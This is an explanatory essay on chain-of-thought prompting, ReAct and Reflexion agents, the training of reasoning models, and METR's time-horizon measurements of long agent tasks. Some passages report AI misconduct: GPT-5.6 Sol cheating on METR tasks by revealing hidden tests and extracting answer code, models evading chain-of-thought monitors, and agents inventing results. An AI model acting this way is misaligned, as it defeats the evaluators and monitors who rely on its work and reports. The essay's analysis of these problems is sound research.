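Suppose the studio sells a café three menus at €420 each and a poster at €185, takes 10% off the total, and asks a model what the café owes. The answer is €1,300.50. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. If it replies at once, it has to multiply, add and work out a percentage before it produces the first digits. If it first writes "three menus cost €1,260", that sentence becomes part of the context, and the model then only has to add €185. Once it has written €1,445, it only has to take off 10%.

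A model that answers question *x* directly draws its answer *y* from the probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*). A model that writes steps draws a first step *s*₁ from *p*(*s*₁ | *x*), a second from *p*(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁), and so on, and finally draws the answer from *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ). The weights are the same in both cases, but writing steps gives the model more useful text to continue and more computation on questions that need more steps. A wrong step also becomes input, though. If the model wrongly writes that three menus cost €1,240, it will probably add the price of the poster correctly but still get the wrong total.

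### Worked examples

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer or action. To get one, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked examples ahead of each question. Earlier prompts had also contained examples, but only with the bare answers. A prompt in their style, shortened to one example, looks like this:

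```
A printer delivers 3 boxes of 40 menus. The studio already had 15.
How many menus does it have now?
3 boxes of 40 menus is 120 menus. 120 + 15 = 135. The answer is 135.
```

A designer had 23 posters, used 20 and printed 6 more.
How many posters does she have now?
```

When a prompt contains a worked example followed by a second problem, the model continues the pattern and writes out the steps before the answer. Researchers tested this on five families of models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, reports results for Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters (weights) on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. That was slightly better than the 55% solved by an earlier system, which combined a GPT-3 model trained on such problems with a second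 model that checked the answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. The method also helped little on problems that take a single step, and sometimes lowered the score.

Wei and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out why it worked. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples only activated relevant knowledge. Both versions scored about the same as ordinary prompting. In a third, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, where finding the equation is most of the difficulty. So the gain came from the meaningful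 steps that the model wrote before its answer.

### "Let's think step by step"

Worked examples take effort to write, and they suit one kind of problem. Kojima and colleagues replaced them with a single sentence:

```
The studio had 14 unpaid invoices. Customers paid half of them,
and the studio then sent 5 more. How many are unpaid?
Let's think step by step.
```

One prompting procedure queries the model twice. The first query produces the reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, the model's own reasoning from the first query, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes with a number.

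Adding one sentence that asked for steps raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. When the prompt instead included eight solved problems without their steps, the model reached only 33.8% on MultiArith. With eight examples that showed the steps, it reached 93.0%.

The sentence lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of its gains on other tasks depended on the closing phrase used to ask for the final answer. In a task about tracking a flipped coin, the model without the sentence scored 12.8% with one closing phrase and 53.8% with another. With the sentence, it scored around 90% with either phrase, so part of the apparent improvement came from a badly worded comparison prompt. The arithmetic gains hardly changed with the phrase.

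### ReAct: thoughts between actions

Reasoning alone can't tell a model what is in a bank statement. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined reasoning with tools by prompting a model to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, which is the result of the action. They gave the model one to six examples of complete runs in this format. For the invoice task, part of such an example could read:

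```
Thought: The bank received less than the studio billed.
         A customer may have paid in April.
Action: read_bank(from="2026-04-01", to="2026-04-30")
Observation: 11 payments, all for invoices numbered 1052 or higher.
Thought: Nobody paid a March invoice in April, so lateness is not
         the cause. I should compare the two lists line by line.
```

ReAct enlarges an agent's set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all texts. A thought is an action from *L*. It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but it changes the context from which the model produces its next action.

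To measure the effect of the thoughts, the researchers removed them from the examples and changed nothing else. On ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves objects around a house, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 games and the worst solved 48%, while the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. Without thoughts, the model lost track of where things were or failed to break the goal into parts. On WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, still below the 59.6% reached by human experts.

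The results were more mixed for questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. ReAct beat plain chain of thought at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and they included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

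### Reflexion: a written note on what went wrong

A ReAct agent that fails a task starts the next attempt with the same prompt and tends to fail again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a step between attempts. An evaluator, which may be a test, a simple rule or another model, judges the attempt. If the attempt failed, the model receives the record of it with an instruction along these lines:

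```
This attempt failed. Explain briefly where it went wrong
and what you will do differently next time.
```

The harness adds the resulting note to the prompt for the next attempt and keeps at most three notes. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug and went looking for a lamp, although it had seen one on the desk where it found the mug, and it never managed to use one. In its note, the agent recorded where the lamp was and proposed going there first, and the second attempt succeeded.

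The agent solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts. An agent that could retry but wrote no notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, GPT-4 scored 91% with the method, up from 80% without it.

The programming tests also show that self-critique depends on an outside check. On 50 hard problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. When it wrote and ran its own tests and then reflected on the failures, it solved 68%. When it reflected without tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not determine whether its program was already correct and made harmful edits. Running the tests without writing a reflection left the score at 60%. On a different set of Python problems, the method lowered the score from 80% to 77% because of bad tests: 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong.

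Reflexion also needs a capable model and a task where the agent can find something new to try. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, the agent's notes were unhelpful, and Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four attempts with no sign of progress.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In 2023 developers began letting the model decide the tasks itself. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes Auto-GPT as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously. The user supplied a goal, and Auto-GPT wrote a list of tasks and worked through it. *DANA* (2024), a paper on agent design, explains that Auto-GPT split tasks it couldn't do straight away into smaller ones. Auto-GPT could also search the web, handle files and run Python code.

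BabyAGI had a simpler cycle, which *Exploring the intersection of Generative AI and Software Development* (2023) sets out. The program takes the first task from the list, passes it to a model to carry out and stores the result. It then has a model add tasks and reorder the list, with a prompt roughly like this:

```
Goal: find out why the March accounts do not balance.
Last task: total the March invoices. Result: €48,200.
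Remaining tasks: total the March payments; compare the totals.
Add any new tasks the result calls for, and put the list in order.
```

Both programs attracted a lot of attention, but neither became dependable. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes Auto-GPT's loops to its reliance on chaining one thought to the next and its inability to detect when it was stuck or off task. According to *DANA*, this limited Auto-GPT in practice to jobs slightly too tedious for a person but not complex enough to get it stuck.

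*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found two more weaknesses in similar agents. They often failed because they invented results. One that was meant to research a company's employees made up names and email addresses. Agents that delegated work also left out essential details such as passwords, apparently without recognising that the other agent didn't have them. Three of four agents failed even to list the top articles on the BBC's website. Two of them took articles from the wrong part of the page, and one browsed the wrong page.

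If the model invents a result for a task on its list, the program crosses the task off and the model plans the next tasks around the false result. The models of 2023 were poor at judging whether they had finished a task, and the list gave them more occasions to misjudge it. The list itself was probably not the main problem, since current agents such as Codex also keep one. The 2023 survey nevertheless called these programs an important step towards artificial general intelligence. They made the model more autonomous by letting it run for longer without a person, but they didn't change its weights, so its underlying abilities stayed the same.

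### How training took over

The early papers already contained signs that training would work better than prompting. Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on two smaller versions of PaLM, and prompting with it performed worst of four methods because these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. When the researchers trained the models further on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter version outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion version, and the trained 62-billion version outperformed every prompting method on the full 540-billion model.

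Reasoning models take this further through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model many problems whose solutions a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code with tests. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, and training adjusts the weights to make chains like those that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write the chains by hand. Helpful habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, become part of how the model normally continues a text. The same procedure works when the model uses tools, if a program can check the outcome.

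Developers also train agentic behaviour into models that don't write a long chain of thought. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without built-in reasoning, on many kinds of agent runs. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes better tool calling and instruction following as aims of GPT-5's training. A developer no longer has to show the model what a thought or a tool call looks like, as the ReAct researchers did.

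The newest models have built-in, adjustable reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, developers can't turn off the thinking mode of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, among others. These models still answer easy queries directly, and how much they think about the rest depends on the query's difficulty and an "effort" level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar setting, which developers can't switch off entirely for GPT-6 Astra. Kojima and colleagues had to add a sentence to the prompt to elicit reasoning, whereas developers now choose an effort level.

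### What a prompt still adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* of April 2025 gives a rare measurement of what a few lines of prompt do for an agent. It recommends three reminders:

- Persistence: "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved".
- Tools: read the files when unsure, and "do NOT guess or make up an answer".
- Planning: plan before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards.

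Together, the three reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by "close to 20%". In a separate comparison, asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these figures are relative gains or percentage points. The model's best score was 55%. If that score includes the reminders, the model would have scored about 46% without them if the gain was relative, or about 35% if it was in percentage points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* puts the model 21.4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-4o. A relative gain seems more likely, because a gain of 20 points would mean that three short instructions improved the score almost as much as a new model did.

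The reminder about persistence matters because a reply without a tool call ends the run. A model that responds like a chatbot may write "Next I would open the test file" and stop without opening it. The longer prompt that OpenAI used to get its best score includes an instruction to make any tool call the model announces, which suggests that this failure was common.

Asking a model to reason step by step helps much less than it used to. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the second "Prompting Science Report" from the Wharton business school, tested eight models on 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It asked each question 25 times per prompt because a model's answers can vary.

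| Type of model | Average gain from "Think step by step", compared with answering directly | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without built-in reasoning | From 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) to 13.5% (Gemini Flash 2.0) | 35–600% |
| Reasoning models | 2.9% (o3-mini), 3.1% (o4-mini), −3.3% (Gemini Flash 2.5) | 20–80% |

Step-by-step prompting could raise a model's average score while making its answers less consistent. With it, the number of questions Gemini Pro 1.5 got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. The comparison also makes step-by-step prompting look more useful than it is, because the direct prompt forbade any explanation or thinking. When Meincke and colleagues gave neither instruction, many of the models still wrote out steps. The study covers exam questions, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains from instructions about tools or when to stop.

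The companies' guides to their 2026 models describe typical behaviour and suggest prompts, but don't report scores for them. Some of the advice reverses that of 2025. The long GPT-4.1 prompt told the model to test its code many times, whereas OpenAI now offers a prompt to stop GPT-6 Astra from running too many tests on small changes. Anthropic advises developers to delete old instructions such as "If in doubt, use" a given tool, because they make newer models use the tool too often. Newer models have already learned in training the habits that these prompts once encouraged, so prompting for them again leads to excess.

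Other instructions set when the agent should act alone and when it should consult the user. Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question, so OpenAI suggests instructing it to infer what the user wants and carry on unless a step is destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also recommends that the agent finish all the preparation before it asks for approval, so that the user judges a concrete result. But the same sample prompt forbids unrequested warnings and approval steps based on hypothetical risk, so the model has to judge which risks are hypothetical.

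Small differences in wording can also affect whether an agent acts. If a user asks Claude whether it can "suggest some changes", it may only suggest them, while "change this function" leads it to make the change. Developers can make an agent more or less autonomous with a paragraph of standing instructions. Anthropic provides one that makes Claude act by default and another that makes it wait until the user clearly asks.

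### Three prompts for the invoices

The bookkeeper could give her agent the task in several ways. The shortest is a bare question:

```
Why don't the March invoices match the bank statement?
```

An agent trained to use tools will probably look at the records, but it has to decide how much evidence is enough. It might find the €45 bank charge, report it as the explanation and leave out the other €2,100. It might also start correcting the books if it has the tools, since the question doesn't rule that out.

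The second prompt adds Kojima's sentence:

```
Why don't the March invoices match the bank statement?
Let's think step by step.
```

Adding the sentence to the prompt would have led a 2022 model to produce an orderly list of possibilities and perhaps subtract the totals correctly. A current reasoning model would work through the problem without it. The sentence also gives the agent no new facts, limits or standard for a finished job. The agent may write a longer argument that a customer paid late and still not open the April statement.

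The third prompt states the goal, the tools, the limits and a stopping rule:

```
Find out why the March 2026 invoices and the bank statement differ.
Use the invoice list, the bank entries and the studio's mail.
If a result has several pages, read all of them.
Do not change any records or write to customers.
Support each cause with a record, and label anything you only suspect.
Stop when the causes add up to the whole difference, or when the
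records cannot settle the rest. Then report the causes, any amount
still unexplained, and the corrections you suggest.
```

Most of these lines guard against a particular mistake. The line about pages prevents the agent from ruling out a late payment after reading only half of the April statement. The stopping rule keeps it working after it finds the €45, because subtracting that amount shows that most of the gap remains. The agent also has to support each cause with a record, since a correct total doesn't prove that the causes are right. This makes it more likely to search the mail before it reports that the studio billed Harbour Café twice. It is also allowed to say that part of the gap remains unexplained, so it doesn't have to invent a cause.

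This is close to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 to state the acceptance criteria and when the agent should continue or ask for help. The ban on changing records is still only a written instruction, though, so if a wrong cancellation would cause serious problems, the studio should also withhold the tool. Writing the prompt also takes some thought, because the bookkeeper has to work out in advance what a satisfactory answer looks like.

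### Whether a prompt creates an ability or reveals one

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one model's score on arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the sums, and Kojima and colleagues conclude that such prompts bring out abilities hidden in the model. The failures of weaker models support this conclusion. Small models did not benefit from worked examples, and StarChat-beta gained nothing from Reflexion, as one would expect if a prompt can only draw on what the model learned in training.

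But a prompt can also supply part of the solution. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined ReAct and attributed its success on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results, and trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. If so, the model was partly copying a solution that a person had written. This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which prompts with the same examples but without the thoughts did much worse. Still, because ReAct is so sensitive to synonyms, its success is weak evidence for a general ability to plan.

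Elicitation gets a model to use an ability it already has, while acquisition gives it a new one. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any lasting ability was there before. Writing out steps still lets the model solve problems that it can't solve in a single reply, much as a person may need paper to multiply two long numbers. The ability then belongs to the model and its notes together, so it seems pointless to argue over whether the model already had it or the notes created it.

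Training can give a model skills it lacked. The small PaLM models did badly when prompted with ReAct but well after training on 3,000 runs, so prompting them was no substitute for changing their weights. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills and how much it makes existing ones more reliable. It rewards chains of steps that the model itself has produced, so at first it can reinforce only solutions the model already reaches occasionally. Over many rounds, however, the model may combine such steps into solutions it would almost never have found before.

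The prompt affects what a test of an agent can prove. The early arithmetic scores show that a model can fail with one prompt and still have the ability being tested. Success with a detailed prompt may depend heavily on the person who wrote it. If the bookkeeper had written "pair the payments by customer and amount, then look for bank charges and duplicates", the agent would have solved the case using her method. A system that copes with an unfamiliar problem has to find the method itself, so ARC-AGI-3, a later test of adaptability, uses only a very short prompt.

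### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the written reasons are the ones that produced the model's answer or action. Wei and colleagues found some evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning in some way, since the model's scores improved only when the reasoning came before the answer. Yao and colleagues showed that a person can redirect a ReAct agent by editing one of its thoughts mid-run. In the invoice run, deleting the sentence about a late payment would have made the agent less likely to search the April statement.

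The text can still be incomplete or wrong. Yao and colleagues checked correct answers to HotpotQA questions and found invented facts or reasoning in 14% of those from chain of thought and 6% of those from ReAct. In these cases, the model's stated argument didn't support its answer. Most of the computation behind each token never appears in the text, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet fully describe the computations behind an answer. An explanation the agent gives after acting is even weaker evidence, because it played no part in producing the action.

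Developers now supervise agents by having a second system, a monitor, read their chains of thought for signs that they are planning something they shouldn't. This works only if the agent reveals such plans in the text. OpenAI reports that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers had told them to. It found no evidence that the models concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitoring is more dependable for a long investigation than for a single harmful command, which a model may be able to produce without writing out any steps.

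## Why long tasks fail: how errors accumulate

The invoice agent needed eight passes to explain the March accounts. At that rate, a full year would take 96, and on any of them the model might request the wrong month or miss a second page of results. With that many chances for error, an agent can be good at every kind of step and still rarely finish the job.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps go, and a single error ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes about 92% of eight-step runs but only 37% of 100-step runs.

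By the same formula, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes runs ten times as long feasible.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, and doing so costs nothing, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The run succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, repair has this effect:

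| Steps in the run | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

Over 100 steps, an agent that fixes 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors but fixes none.

### What the formulas leave out

Errors in real runs are not independent. They may cluster in particular runs, for instance because some requests are ambiguous. If half of all runs had an error rate of 2% per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of the 100-step runs would succeed instead of 37%. Dependence within a run can instead lower the success rate, because one error can lead to others. A model that has misread the bank statement builds its next steps on the misreading, so it is less accurate halfway through a long task than on a fresh one.

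Steps also differ in difficulty. Most of the invoice agent's passes were simple look-ups, but thinking to search the café's mail was harder. An agent that never fails at 99 steps and has a 37% chance of succeeding at the hundredth has about the same overall success rate as one with a 1% error rate at every step. Better checking would help an agent whose errors are spread across the task, but it would do little for one that doesn't know how to take the hard step.

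Not every error ruins a run, either. The agent's wrong guess about a late payment led to one extra pass. But if the agent had sent the café an angry reminder, it could not have undone that, however quickly it noticed the mistake.

The most generous assumption is that repairs are free. Repairs use up passes and fill the context window, and an agent can also "repair" work that was already right, as GPT-4 did in the Reflexion experiments when it had no tests to go by. The share of errors an agent repairs also depends on the kind of error, because only some produce an error message. If an agent made equal numbers of errors with and without messages, and fixed all of the first kind and none of the second, it would repair half its errors, which is the middle column of the table.

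### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures how agents' success declines with task length by giving them about 230 tasks of many different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

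To measure how long a task is, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

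For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. METR (2026) sets out the model in a March post on its assumptions. Written without the logarithms, it is:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and β to fit the curve to the model's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% for tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

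A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's turn lengths. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. The four hours are how long the work would take a person new to it. A freelancer who had never seen the studio's accounts would take longer over them than the bookkeeper, who knows the customers.

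A long task, in METR's sense, must also consist of connected work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. On this measure, reconciling twelve unconnected months of accounts would count as no longer than reconciling one, even though the chance of getting all twelve right falls with every month added. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

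### The horizons of 2025 and 2026

When METR first published the method, it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at under an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50% success rate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. That same month, one of the paper's main authors noted in a METR (2026) post on the method's limitations that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Press reports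 now usually give a doubling time of about four months.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its January figures. It had fitted its curves with regularisation, in this case a penalty on steep slopes, which is meant to stop a curve from following its data too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so the 89-day doubling time was probably somewhat too short.

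METR has since extended the measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

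### How far to trust the numbers

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little left with which to set an upper bound. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and estimated the rest.

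Earlier measurements had a similar weakness at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range where the leading models of 2025 made their progress. A company whose model happened to be good at those 14 tasks could rise a lot on the chart.

METR's March post shows that a few results can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a developer might have used in training, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Failures on short tasks can also raise the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nine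 hours instead of twelve. A few surprising failures on short tasks make the fitted success curve flatter, so it falls below 50% at a longer task length.

The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

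A problem of another kind arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

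| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three estimates is sound, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it legitimately, so scoring the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Scoring it as a success measures skill at finding loopholes. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

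All these figures also come from tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks, although the models it covered are now old. Work inside companies also seems to be harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours.

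### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its success rate then declines as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

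```
P(success) = 2^(−t / h)
```

This is the formula *p*ⁿ again, with each minute as a step. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. One measured horizon is enough to predict the horizon at any other success rate. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the 80% horizon is *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*, and the 99% horizon is about *h*/70. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes.

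Ord suggests that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. He also noticed that people's success in METR's data fell more slowly as tasks got longer than it would have at a constant failure rate, perhaps because people are better at recovering from their mistakes.

METR's 80% horizons provide a test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on that model. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's original suite. METR's March post implies the value for Opus 4.6.

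| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | A little over 1 h |

The prediction is too high every time, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. Earlier models also fell short of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, reports 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones, whereas a constant rate implies about a third. Opus 4.5 does better on long tasks than its failure rate on fairly short ones would suggest.

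A likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results.

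Differences of this kind can produce the whole gap even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose that at every length, 30% of tasks suit the agent badly and have a half-life of 20 minutes, while the other 70% suit it well and have a half-life of ten hours. The overall success rate then falls to 80% at 26 minutes and to 50% at 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly the values for Opus 4.5. At 26 minutes, nearly all the failures come from the badly suited tasks. By five hours, the agent fails almost all of those, and its overall success rate declines slowly because the tasks it can still complete are the ones that suit it well. Many other mixtures would fit these two numbers just as well, so the example shows only that a mixture could explain the gap.

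Part of the gap may also come from how METR fits its curves. The values for Opus 4.5 date from before the March correction, and the old penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower their 80% horizons. According to the March post, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's 0.32. Both might not apply, but the possibility makes it risky to rely heavily on the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's model as a special case but also allows the failure rate to rise or fall with the length of the task. It predicted held-out results about as well as METR's usual curve, so the data do not clearly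 favour either shape.

With Ord's model, the studio could give Opus 4.5 software jobs of an hour and a half and expect four in five to succeed. To expect the same success rate on METR's curve, it should keep jobs under half an hour. If tasks differ as much as GPT-5's results suggest, a job's length is a poor guide to success, and the studio would learn more by trying the agent on a few old jobs of the same kind.

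### Losing accuracy along the way

METR's tasks require planning, knowledge and careful execution, so a failure could come from any of the three. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number attached, then sent it a few of the words on each turn. The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. It already had the information and the method, so it had nothing to plan and could in principle go on indefinitely.

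Some small models performed nearly perfectly on the first turn and then deteriorated, while larger models of the same family kept the total correct for many more turns. Their accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a fixed *p*. Two models with nearly the same score on a short test can therefore differ widely in how many turns they stay accurate.

Models become less accurate during long tasks partly because their context fills up and partly because it contains their own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, and measured the model's accuracy on the next turn. Accuracy was somewhat lower after a long history even when every earlier answer was right, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning.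 It is a fairly natural result of how language models work, since a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

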